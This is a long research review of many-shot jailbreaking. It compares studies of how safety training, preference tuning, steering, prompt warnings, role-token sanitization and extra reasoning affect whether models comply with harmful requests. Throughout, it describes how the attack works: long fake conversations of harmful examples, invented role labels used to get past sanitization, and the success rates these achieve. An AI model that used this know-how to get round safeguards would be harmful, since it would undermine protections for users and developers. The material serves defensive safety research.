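Arora and colleagues ran this kind of test on models small enough to train from scratch. Their training text came from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates a random sequence using a set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step, it emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves to another state with fixed probabilities. The five hidden Markov models used the same symbols but different probabilities, so they produced text with different statistics.

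The toy models had the same architecture as GPT-2. Each test prompt consisted of short sequences from a single source, with a separator between them. As the sequences accumulated, a model with at least three layers could identify the source and predict the next sequence better. Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law to these curves. The fit gives a prior for each source and the probability that the model assigns to a source's own symbols once it has identified the source. They treat this probability as the model's knowledge.

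They then trained the models further on text from one favoured source, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Small amounts of SFT changed the prior strongly and the knowledge very little, but larger amounts also reduced the models' knowledge of the other four sources.

Model size can easily confound the experiment's result. When every model trained for the same number of steps, the small models lost their knowledge of the disfavoured sources much faster than the large ones, which made SFT look more superficial in large models. But the small models had not finished learning the sources, and most of the gap disappeared when all the models trained with the same amount of compute.

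### Preference training in the toy models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy from before the training. For each pair it calculates

margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred text) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected text)

and adjusts the weights to increase this margin. Only the difference between the two terms counts. If training halves the probability of the preferred text and cuts that of the rejected text to a hundredth, the margin is −0.7 + 4.6 = 3.9. By this measure the training has succeeded, although the model has become less likely to produce either text.

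In the toy experiment, the preferred text for DPO came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the other four. DPO reduced the models' knowledge of all five sources, including the favoured one, using at most a tenth as much data as the largest SFT runs. The under-trained small models lost all knowledge of the favoured source.

DPO also changed the shape of the curves, so that every law fitted them worse. The typical error was about 3 per cent of the average probability before any further training, 7 per cent after SFT and 8 per cent after DPO. The error grew with the amount of training. For the largest toy model, the Bayesian law's error rose from 3 per cent with the least SFT to 11 per cent with the most. The estimates are therefore least reliable after heavy training, which is also where knowledge seems to decline. (Some of the increase may be arithmetic, since the measure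 divides by an average probability that falls as a model loses knowledge.)

A newer toy study, *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a model can stop showing a response without losing the information behind it. The study trained small networks to predict labels that usually followed a simple threshold rule and sometimes a richer interval rule. After further training, the networks were slow to adopt the interval rule when the evidence favoured it. The training data had shifted their prior, and the training objective had changed how sharp their predictions were. The missing response could still be decoded from the networks' internal activity and largely recovered.

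### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Nobody knows the true priors of a real language model, so Arora and colleagues ran the same tests as before on Llama 3.1 8B Base and its post-trained counterpart, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and compared the two. For the harmful requests, they measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase that leads into a compliant answer, rather than judging whole answers.

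The Instruct model had lower fitted priors for all four unsafe behaviours. With enough examples, the posterior (the weight on the unsafe behaviour after the examples) still approached 1. Arora and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". They suggested that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with pre-training, to change task knowledge.

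The other values from the same fits do not support the word "merely". In the table, the ceiling is the fitted probability that the model gives the demonstrated response once it has adopted the behaviour. The efficiency is the coefficient that converts real examples into ideal ones. The personality tests have a range of ceilings because the fit covers both the trait and its opposite.

| Test | Ceiling, Base | Ceiling, Instruct | Efficiency, Base | Efficiency, Instruct |
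|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |

Tuning changed more than the prior, because otherwise the Base and Instruct figures would match. The ceiling for harmful requests fell by more than half, which in the toy experiments would count as lost knowledge. On the personality tests, the ceiling rose to almost 1, while the efficiency fell by more than half.

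These differences do not prove that tuning erased anything. The Instruct model may tend to open compliant answers with different words, which would lower its ceiling without making it less able to comply. The Base model performed worse in longer prompts, which may explain its low ceilings on the personality tests. A lower ceiling combined with a higher efficiency can also produce nearly the same curve, so the fitted values are uncertain, including those for the priors.

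The posterior saturates partly because of how the law is constructed. The fitting procedure requires each behaviour to give its own examples a higher probability than the alternative does, so by Bayes' theorem the weight on the demonstrated behaviour must approach 1 as examples accumulate. The measurements can only determine how soon this happens and whether the context window is long enough for it.

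The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and Meta had trained the Instruct model on conversations with long runs of unsafe examples, so it may not represent ordinary safety training. The Bayesian law's error for this model was 19 per cent on harmful requests, compared with about 2 per cent on the personality tests. Other curves fitted about as well, including the logistic curve, which has no prior. Arora and colleagues say for this reason that they have not proved language models to be Bayesian learners. Their results support the narrower conclusion that instruction tuning made the unsafe behaviours less likely at the start, but examples could still bring them back.

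### The same model after each stage of training

Developers rarely release the intermediate versions of a model, but those of OLMo 3.1 32B did. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* uses these versions to compare the model after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The prompts contained 8, 16 or 32 examples of compliance with harmful requests, together with a varying number of ordinary questions and helpful answers. The researchers described the results with the equation

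log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ log(harmless examples + 1)

After SFT, β₂ was 0.092, so adding 32 harmless examples to a prompt multiplied the odds of compliance with a harmful request by about 1.4. After DPO, β₂ was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it stayed there after reinforcement learning.

A change in the prior alone would alter β₀ but not β₂. After preference training, helpful answers to ordinary questions no longer made harmful compliance more likely, so the training evidently changed what counts as evidence in this model. This agrees with the toy finding that DPO affects more than the prior. It does not show that harmful examples became any less influential, and the researchers leave open whether the model's internal representations changed.

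### Steering as an artificial change of prior

The activation steering described earlier changes a model's behaviour without any training, by adding a pattern called a steering vector to its internal activity. To compute the vector for a personality trait, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over answers that fit the trait and subtracted the average over answers that do not. Steering worked well at only one or a few layers, such as layer 12 in this model.

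The experiment tested 29 steering strengths. Steering towards the trait moved the whole many-shot curve to the left, so that fewer examples produced the same behaviour, and steering away moved it to the right. A change in the model's prior would also shift the whole curve left or right.

The results fit the belief model, in which a given amount of steering adds the same quantity to the log-odds however many examples the prompt contains. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the model has prior log-odds of −6 and a crossover point at 55 shots, and evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots.

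| Shots | Steered away (−3) | No steering | Steered towards (+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 65% |
| 55 | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 124 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

The same push of +3 raises the probability by less than 5 percentage points in an empty prompt and by more than 56 points after 20 shots. As additivity predicts, a slightly longer prompt or slightly stronger steering can suddenly switch the model from one behaviour to the other near the crossover point, even though the log-odds change smoothly throughout. A small change in a model's prior may therefore have almost no visible effect in a test without examples but a very large effect at some greater prompt length.

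The experiments show what a shifted prior looks like in a real model, but they do not show that safety training produces one. Bigelow and colleagues steered post-trained models and did not compare them with base models. Their tests used one-word answers, mostly "yes" or "no", rather than long answers to harmful requests. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

One exploratory result also complicates the idea that steering and examples move a model along the same internal line. Bigelow and colleagues recalculated the psychopathy vector in prompts that already contained examples. After a single example, the vector pointed in a noticeably different direction from the original. The new vectors also had a weaker effect when scaled to the original length. The team found this counter-intuitive and has no explanation yet.

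### Refusal inside the model as examples accumulate

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tracks how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B internally represent a fixed harmful question as the number of harmful examples before it grows. The researchers first mapped the models' internal activity in two dimensions, using ordinary harmful and harmless requests. They then placed the question on the map after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. After one example, it lay among the harmful requests, which the models refuse. After 16, it lay among the harmless ones, and the positions after 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between the two.

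The researchers conclude that each example adds a small, consistent shift. But the number of examples doubles at each step, so an equal shift per doubling would produce the same order. They also argue that reading the examples acts like a brief fine-tuning on harmful data, but without changing the weights. Their derivation is a first-order approximation that averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them. For similar examples, it would predict about the same shift after 16 as after one, unless the size of each implicit training step also grew. The derivation may therefore explain the direction of the shift, but not why the shift keeps growing with more examples.

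The drift on the map is also hard to interpret, because the map's main axis separates harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than refusal from compliance. *HARC* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B represents harmfulness and refusal along different directions, which diverge most in the late layers. A model could therefore stop recognising a request as harmful, or it could recognise the harm and fail to refuse. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied a related attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. It found that models represented the same harmful response as less harmful when more of the conversation preceded it.

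Other jailbreaks appear to suppress refusal without removing its causes. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) examines ten features linked to safety in Qwen3-8B. In six, successful jailbreaks lowered the feature's activity by strengthening other features that suppress it, while its usual inputs continued to drive it. Switching off a single feature could reverse up to 82.5 per cent of refusals, but attempts to restore refusal rarely succeeded, which suggests that it depends on several features together. The jailbreaks were not many-shot prompts, which may work differently.

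*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines a different trait, comparing the internal mechanisms of a base model and its tuned version to study why models agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The attention heads that carry the user's opinion were already present in the base model. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, and barely changed the retrieval of the correct answer. This supports the view that post-training mostly adjusts existing mechanisms, but here it amplified a behaviour, and suppressing one may work differently.

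Behavioural evidence also suggests that learning from examples and complying are separate processes. In one test, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* began every example answer with the same neutral word. Llama 3.1 8B copied that word in 87 per cent of its refusals, so it had learned from the examples and still refused. Gemma 4 31B almost never copied the examples' format when it refused, as if refusal overrode whatever it had learned from the prompt. A single prior for "the demonstrated behaviour" describes neither model well, because format and compliance can have different starting points and respond to the examples at different rates.

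The missing experiment would track the harmfulness and refusal directions separately in a base model and its tuned version, from one shot to several hundred. The drift measurements stop at 16 shots. For comparison, Claude 2.0 still refused almost every policy-breaking request at that number of shots.

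## Training models to resist: does the slope change, or only the starting point?

If safety training only makes a harmful answer less likely at the start, a longer prompt can cancel its effect. Adding examples helps an attacker little if training also flattens the slope. Two studies directly measured whether training changes the slope and got different results. Anil and colleagues found that every kind of training they tried raised the starting point but did not change the slope. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery removed most of the slope from a small open model with brief fine-tuning.

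### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues first asked whether developers could solve the problem with more of their usual training. They measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of fixed harmful answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary dialogues. They tested insults for both kinds of training and, for reinforcement learning, also tested replies to deceptive requests.

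The intercept rose as training went on, so harmful answers became less likely in short prompts, but the slope did not become shallower. (One caption in the paper describes the intercept as falling, but the text makes clear that it rose.)

The rise in the intercept could have been an artefact, because reinforcement learning can make a model concentrate its probability on fewer replies, which raises the NLL of any unlikely text, harmful or not. To check, the team recalculated Claude 2.0's probabilities for insults at different temperatures, a setting that spreads probability more evenly as it increases. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept a little, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

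### Training on many-shot prompts

Anil and colleagues next trained a model on the attack itself. They built prompts of 1 to 10 shots in which the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or benign, and they used all eight combinations. The correct final answer was always benign. They fine-tuned the model on up to about 1.07 billion tokens and tested it on prompts of 1 to 30 shots.

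Again, the intercept rose and the slope hardly changed. Training made the model less likely to give a harmful answer at the start, but adding harmful examples to the prompt still made one more likely.

The slope did flatten for benign answers. After enough training, benign examples in the prompt no longer made a benign answer more likely, because the model already gave one as readily without examples as with them. Training can therefore flatten a slope by making the demonstrated behaviour the default, but this does not help against behaviour that developers want to prevent.

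The team applied reinforcement learning to a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been trained with it. They replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots, and a second model penalised harmful replies. This training raised the intercept but did not change the slope. The result was qualitatively the same when many-shot attacks made up as many as half of all the training prompts.

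Reinforcement learning also made the fixed benign answers less likely. The researchers suggest that the model's style had drifted away from the wording of the test answers. This drift may also explain part of the rise in the NLL of the harmful answers. If so, judging by the intercept would overestimate how much protection the training gave. The targeted experiments measured only NLL, not how often the trained models would comply.

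### Why a higher starting point may not be enough

Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But context windows have grown since then, and a million-token window can hold nearly 3,000 shots.

They also point out that other jailbreaks can lower the intercept when combined with many-shot prompts, which undoes the gain from training. They think a lasting solution has to bring the slope close to zero or raise the floor, K, and none of their training did either. They leave open whether a qualitatively different kind of training would work, but they expect it to have side effects because a model probably uses the same mechanism to learn from harmless examples.

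### A flatter slope in Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in one pass through about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that contained 8 to 65 insults or 8 to 49 answers to harmful requests and ended in a polite reply or a refusal. There were 24 prompts of each kind at every length, which would make about 2,400 of the 4,000 examples. The rest were ordinary conversations of various lengths and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

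Half of the many-shot prompts used Llama's own role labels, and the other half put the whole fake conversation inside a single user message with invented labels. The researchers trained the model only on the final, proper reply, so it wasn't trained to produce the harmful replies earlier in the prompt.

The table shows the results for the longest test prompts, which had 28 shots for set 3 and 48 for the other sets. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the average NLL per token each time the number of shots doubles. A negative slope means adding examples makes the harmful answer more likely.

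| Test | Source used in training? | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Yes | 96–97% | 0–3% | +0.001 |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | Yes | 44–46% | 2% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | No | 29% | 1% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | No | 21–22% | 4% | +0.002 |

The slope for insults was −0.013 before training and indistinguishable from zero afterwards. On sets 2 and 3, the slope after training was slightly positive, so additional harmful examples made the harmful answer less likely. Neither set appeared in training, so the model had learned more than how to handle particular requests. Oddly, the slope stayed clearly negative only for set 1, which came from the same source as the training data.

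With no examples in the prompt, the original model gave inappropriate answers in 1 to 8 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned model in 0 to 4 per cent. None of the differences was statistically significant. This is almost the reverse of the 2024 result, because the starting rate barely moved while the effect of the examples nearly disappeared. However, when rates are this low, even a large change in NLL can be hard to detect, so the starting probability may have fallen too.

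Ackerman and Panickssery tried two other forms of training. In one, they added distinct patterns to the model's internal activity to mark text from the user and text from the assistant. This did no better than fine-tuning alone. In the other, they also trained the model to predict some of the fake assistant's harmful replies, so that it might learn to tell the fake assistant from the real one. This flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

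### Side effects of the training

The fine-tuned model did not become overcautious. It refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that look harmful, taken from the OR-Bench benchmark, than it did before fine-tuning, while refusing truly harmful requests at least as often.

To test in-context learning, Ackerman and Panickssery gave both versions of the model strings of ones and zeros paired with strings of "evens" and "odds", without explaining the rule. Both learned it equally well from up to 64 examples. This is evidence that training a model to ignore harmful examples need not stop it learning from useful ones, but they tested only one simple task, and the training had included other puzzles of that general kind.

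The fine-tuned model was slightly worse at conversation. Its average score on MT-Bench, which rates replies out of 10, was 7.73, compared with 7.85 for the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. But when two language models compared replies side by side in long harmless conversations, they chose the original model's 52 to 59 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18 to 23 per cent. The fine-tuned model wrote fewer explanations and lists. The judges rated its refusals higher because it adapted them to the request instead of giving a stock sentence. The researchers expect that more varied harmless conversations in the training data would fix the change of style.

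### Why the two studies may disagree

The experiments differ in almost every respect. The table compares the supervised training in each.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Shots in training prompts | 1–10 | 8–65 |
| Shots in test prompts | 1–30 | 0–48 |
| Amount of training text | Up to 1.07 billion tokens | At most 33 million tokens |
| Invented role labels | None described | Half of many-shot prompts |
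| NLL of an answer | Sum over its tokens | Average over its tokens |

Too little training is not the explanation, since Anil and colleagues used at least thirty times as much text.

The range of prompt lengths is a more likely cause. Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery never tested a longer prompt than the model had trained on, so their flat lines only show what happens within the training range. But range can't be the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues' curves would then have been flat up to about 10 shots and fallen only after that, and their paper describes no such bend.

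Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels, reporting that without those prompts the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that always sees the same labels can learn to refuse only when it meets that exact format, whereas a model that sees changing labels has to recognise the pattern of misbehaviour.

The models had also been trained differently beforehand. The 2024 reinforcement learning started from a model that had had none, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had been through all of Meta's safety training, including training against many-shot prompts. The extra 4,000 examples may have strengthened a response it had already partly learned. Size may matter too. Ackerman and Panickssery concede that an 8-billion-parameter model may resist some prompts only because it can't make sense of unfamiliar labels.

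The logarithmic scale could also explain part of the disagreement. In the belief model described earlier, each example adds to the log-odds of the harmful behaviour, and a lower prior does not change the amount added. But a lower prior makes the line look flatter on a logarithmic scale, because the same fall in NLL is a smaller fraction of a larger total. The table shows this for a one-word answer, using the earlier example in which evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots.

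| Prior log-odds | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 48 shots | Apparent slope (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| −12 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 0.14 |
| −24 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 0.06 |

Fitting power laws to these three models would suggest that training had almost eliminated in-context learning, although each example has as much effect as before. A flatter line is therefore weak evidence that examples have lost their effect, while a rising line is much stronger evidence because a change in the prior alone cannot produce one. The slope of +0.010 on set 2 suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned to refuse in response to a run of harmful examples.

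### Does the protection last in longer prompts?

On set 1, the only test with a downward slope, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that their fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers at around 256 shots (32,000 tokens). They judged that such answers start to appear when the NLL per token drops to about 1.0, and based the estimate on that threshold. They could not check it because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens.

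The projection is very sensitive to that threshold, because a shallow line must extend a long way to fall even slightly. Their results provide two other possible thresholds. When the examples had invented labels, the original model reached a logarithm of −0.06 at 48 shots and still answered properly 99 per cent of the time. With the standard labels it reached −0.11, and 44 to 46 per cent of its answers were harmful. Extending the fine-tuned model's line to each level gives very different projections.

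| Level of log NLL | Behaviour of the original model at that level | Shots for the fine-tuned model to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed start of harmful answers | About 300 |
| −0.06 | 1% harmful answers | About 14,000 |
| −0.11 | 44–46% harmful answers | About 330,000 |

These are rough extrapolations from rounded figures, and the same NLL may not mean the same behaviour in a different format or after fine-tuning. On these estimates, the published slope is compatible with both failure at 40,000 tokens and safety throughout a million-token window. The slope may also change once prompts are longer than those used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery consider this risk modest because the slope stayed the same up to hundreds of shots in the 2024 study. But training had not flattened the slope in that study's models, so the study could not test whether flattening achieved on short prompts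 wears off in longer ones.

Testing the fine-tuned model with more shots could settle the matter, since Llama 3.1 models accept up to 128,000 tokens. At about 125 tokens a shot, the window fits roughly 1,000 shots, four times the number at which the model is projected to fail. Kim and colleagues used the full window, but they tested Meta's own Instruct models rather than the fine-tuned version, so their results are evidence about Meta's training and don't test the projection.

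### Meta's training against many-shot prompts

Meta says its training neutralised attacks of up to 256 shots, but it gives few details. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives results only for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta tested it with a series of unsafe exchanges followed by an unrelated final request. On Meta's benchmarks for long prompts, the model was safer than two unnamed competitors. It refused fewer harmless requests than one of them but more than the other. Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the figures, because the benchmarks are private.

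The training reportedly had little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness. However, Meta had no set of borderline requests for many-shot prompts and did not measure false refusals on them. Meta also does not report how the violation rate changes with the number of shots. A model could pass a 256-shot test because its slope is flat or because it starts far enough from a harmful answer, and Meta's results do not distinguish the two.

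The report confirms that smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data and that Meta adjusted the training mix for each model size. This supports the earlier suspicion that the 8B model resisted better in many-shot tests because of its training rather than its size.

Results from outside tests of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct vary widely. Kim and colleagues recorded no harmful answers at any length from 1 to 512 shots with an ordinary instruction. Ackerman and Panickssery recorded 44 to 46 per cent on set 1 at 48 shots, before their own fine-tuning. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports 63.5 per cent on HarmBench, but gives the shot count as 32 in its main results and 64 in a later passage.

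The choice of requests accounts for some of this, because Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models firmly refuse. The role labels may account for more. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced Llama's own labels with invented ones, the original model gave harmful answers to at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. Kim and colleagues say their examples used the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:", which may have had a similar effect.

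Whatever the cause, Meta's training did not neutralise the attack in the 8B model. It may have done so in the 405B model, which none of these outside tests covered. Whether the training flattened the slope is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues found that the 8B model's NLL fell steadily as prompts grew longer, while its harmful-response rate stayed close to zero at most prompt lengths. One would expect this pattern if training had raised only the starting point, but it is weak evidence because the NLL of most text falls in long prompts.

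### Training on other long conversations

Training models to resist attacks that build up over several turns of conversation also gives partial protection against many-shot prompts. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested two such methods, MTSA (which uses reinforcement learning) and MUSE (which uses direct preference optimisation).

| Model | Harmful answers, original | After MTSA | After MUSE |
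|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

These are large reductions, but they leave a substantial rate of harmful answers. After MUSE, Llama also refused 28 per cent of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution called XSTest, up from 9 per cent. Its score on school arithmetic fell from 78.1 per cent to 75.8 per cent after MUSE and 74.8 per cent after MTSA. The researchers were promoting a rival defence, so they had little incentive to get the best out of either method. They also reported results for the retrained models at only one prompt length, 32 shots, which is not enough to measure the slope.

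A larger project, *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether safety training carries over to prompts longer than those in the training data. The team built 17,000 training examples averaging about 41,000 tokens. (Lu and colleagues' benchmark, also called LongSafety, is a separate work.) The tests covered several kinds of risk, including many-shot jailbreaking, misleading questions and harmful passages in long documents. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained six models on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts of up to 64,000 and 128,000. The table gives the gain in safe responses, in percentage points, for four of the models.

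| Model | 32,000-token limit | 64,000-token limit | 128,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| InternLM3 8B | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

The benefit shrank sharply only in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Ackerman and Panickssery used. This is a mild reason for caution about extending their flat lines to longer prompts. It is only mild because the test prompts averaged about 42,000 tokens, and many would have been the same length whether the limit was 64,000 or 128,000. The tests were also multiple-choice, so they measured whether a model could pick a safe reply, not whether it would write one.

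Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the same questions and answers with the long context removed, adding ordinary long-document training in both cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe responses rose from 43.2 to 50.4 per cent with the short versions and to 54.5 per cent with the full ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 51.4 to 59.1 and 63.7 per cent. In both models, the short versions produced more than 60 per cent of the improvement seen with the full ones, and the rest required training on long prompts.

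## Defences outside the weights: warnings, input filtering, reasoning time and monitoring

Besides safety training, which changes the model itself, a company that runs a model as an online service can edit the prompt before the model reads it or have a second model check the reply. Anil and colleagues acknowledge in Anthropic's 2024 post for general readers that shortening the context window would stop many-shot jailbreaking. But it would also prevent other users from submitting long inputs.

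### Refusals and warnings added to the prompt

Anil and colleagues tested two additions to Claude 2.0's prompts. The first, which Wei and colleagues had proposed, puts examples of refusals before the user's input. The team recorded Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand and used the same 20 question-and-refusal pairs every time.

The second addition is a pair of warnings. A paragraph before the user's text warns the model that the question may be an attempt to trick it into acting against its values, but may also be harmless, and invites it to reflect and to refuse if necessary. A sentence after the final question reminds the model to reply only if doing so is consistent with its principles.

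With 205 harmful shots in the prompt, refusals cut the harmful-response rate from 61 to 54 per cent, while warnings cut it to 2 per cent. The pattern was similar in shorter prompts, down to 8 shots.

The paper's main text places these questions in the deception category, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61 per cent recorded here is much closer to the main experiment's average over the four categories at 205 shots (59 per cent) than to its rate for deception alone (73 per cent).

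The refusals lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.3, and the warnings lowered them by about 4.3. With the warnings, the rate fell to 2 per cent, which was also Claude 2.0's average rate at 16 shots in the main experiment, so the warnings cancelled the effect of nearly 190 examples. The exact figure is uncertain, because 2 per cent of 256 is only five answers, and the refusal classifier could have misjudged that many. The refusals had roughly the same effect as removing 40 of the 205 shots. More refusals might have worked better, but Anil and colleagues consider a defence that must grow with the attack impractical.

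### Why two warnings can outweigh 205 examples

Position may explain part of the difference. The second warning comes immediately before the reply, whereas the 20 refusals come at the start of a prompt of up to 70,000 tokens. In the experiments described earlier, a single safe example at the end of a many-shot prompt substantially lowered the harmful-response rate, and padding was more harmful when it separated an agent's task from the point where the agent had to act. The refusals might have worked much better at the end of the prompt. Anil and colleagues did not try that or test either warning alone, so their results cannot separate the effect of position from that of wording.

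The wording could also matter because a warning changes what the examples are evidence of. A commuter who knows that roadworks have delayed every bus doesn't take late buses as a sign of a new timetable, however many there are. Similarly, if the prompt warns of a possible trick, a long run of compliant answers is weaker evidence of how the assistant normally behaves. In the belief model, each example would then add less to the log-odds, whereas a warning that only pushed the model towards refusal would subtract a constant.

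The published rates don't show whether the warnings subtract a constant or make each example count for less. If they subtract a constant 4.3, the rate should be about 0.5 per cent at 64 shots and 2 per cent at 205, a difference of one harmful answer against five. The rates under the two accounts would diverge only in much longer prompts. With a constant subtraction and the usual gain of about 1.1 per doubling, the rate would return to 50 per cent at around 2,400 shots, which fits in a million-token window. If each example counts for less, the rate would stay lower for longer. Measuring the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers with the warnings in place could have shown the difference at 205 shots, but the team reported only harmful-response rates for these defences.

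The warnings add very little text, so they require almost no extra compute. Their main drawback would be unnecessary refusals, because every innocent prompt would carry them too. Anil and colleagues left measuring this effect to future work, and Anthropic said in its post that it was still studying the trade-off for its newer Claude 3 models.

In the paper, the fall from 61 to 2 per cent came from warnings, which the researchers added to every test prompt. The only classifier in the experiment graded the answers. Some summaries credit the fall to a classifier, a confusion that goes back to the post, where Anil and colleagues introduce the result as one of several methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt". A news article, *LLM Guardrails Fall to a Simple "Many-Shot Jailbreaking" Attack, Anthropic Warns*, repeats this wording. A company could use a classifier to decide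 which prompts need a warning, and so spare ordinary users the warnings, but this experiment does not show how many attacks such a classifier would miss.

### Removing role labels from the user's text

Chat models recognise the start of a user's or an assistant's turn by special tokens. If users can type those tokens, a fake conversation reaches the model in the same form as a real one. Input sanitization removes the tokens, so everything the user sends stays inside a single user message. Anil and colleagues note that consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai also prevent users from inserting invented assistant turns, and that the standard form of the attack needs the developer API.

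Ackerman and Panickssery tested sanitization on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, assuming that an attacker would replace the missing tokens with invented labels. The table shows the share of inappropriate answers at the longest prompts, with a range where the two judges disagreed. The last column is for sanitization combined with the fine-tuning described in the previous section.

| Test | No defence | Sanitization | Sanitization and fine-tuning |
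|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 1–2% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 0–1% |

Sanitization alone almost eliminated harmful answers on three of the four tests and made the slope shallower on those three. On the insult test, the slope stayed at −0.013 and most replies were still insulting.

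The 1 per cent result for set 1 is less secure than it looks, because the NLL was still falling by 0.022 with each doubling of the shots. If that trend continued, the NLL at about 230 shots would reach the level at which the undefended model gave harmful answers nearly half the time. Like the earlier extrapolations from NLL, this is only a rough guide.

Unfamiliar labels gave Claude 2.0 no such protection, probably because it could tell who was speaking from the pattern alone. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted partly because it could not tell who was speaking. If so, sanitization may protect a more capable model much less.

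This defence should inconvenience few ordinary users, as few people have a reason to type a model's special tokens. But it works only where the developer controls the input. Anyone who runs an open model privately can leave it out.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them do so for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks in the study.

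Their clearest many-shot results come from mathematics. The prompt gave the model a problem and told it to ignore any text between two markers, where the researchers placed many worked examples with wrong answers. In one version every answer was 42, in another it was the correct answer plus one, and in a third it was the correct answer multiplied by seven. Longer runs of examples misled the models more often. But for any given number of examples, the attack's success rate tended to zero as the models reasoned for longer.

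In the multiplied-by-seven version, increasing the amount of reasoning at first made the attack more successful. The researchers think that the model could not carry out the demonstrated pattern with almost no reasoning, could follow it with a moderate amount, and could follow the original instruction instead with a larger amount.

The evidence that longer reasoning helps is weaker for harmful requests. Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on requests from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, so extra reasoning had little room to lower the rate. The rate reached 25 per cent when the requests were reworded, and longer reasoning did not clearly lower it. Zaremba and colleagues examined the answers and concluded that many of the reworded requests were ambiguous, so people could disagree about whether an answer broke the rules.

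That explanation is fair, but the study has no case where many-shot prompts often produced clearly harmful answers and longer reasoning then prevented them. The mathematics tests don't fill this gap, because their prompts state the rule to follow. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recall the rule from training and judge whether it applies.

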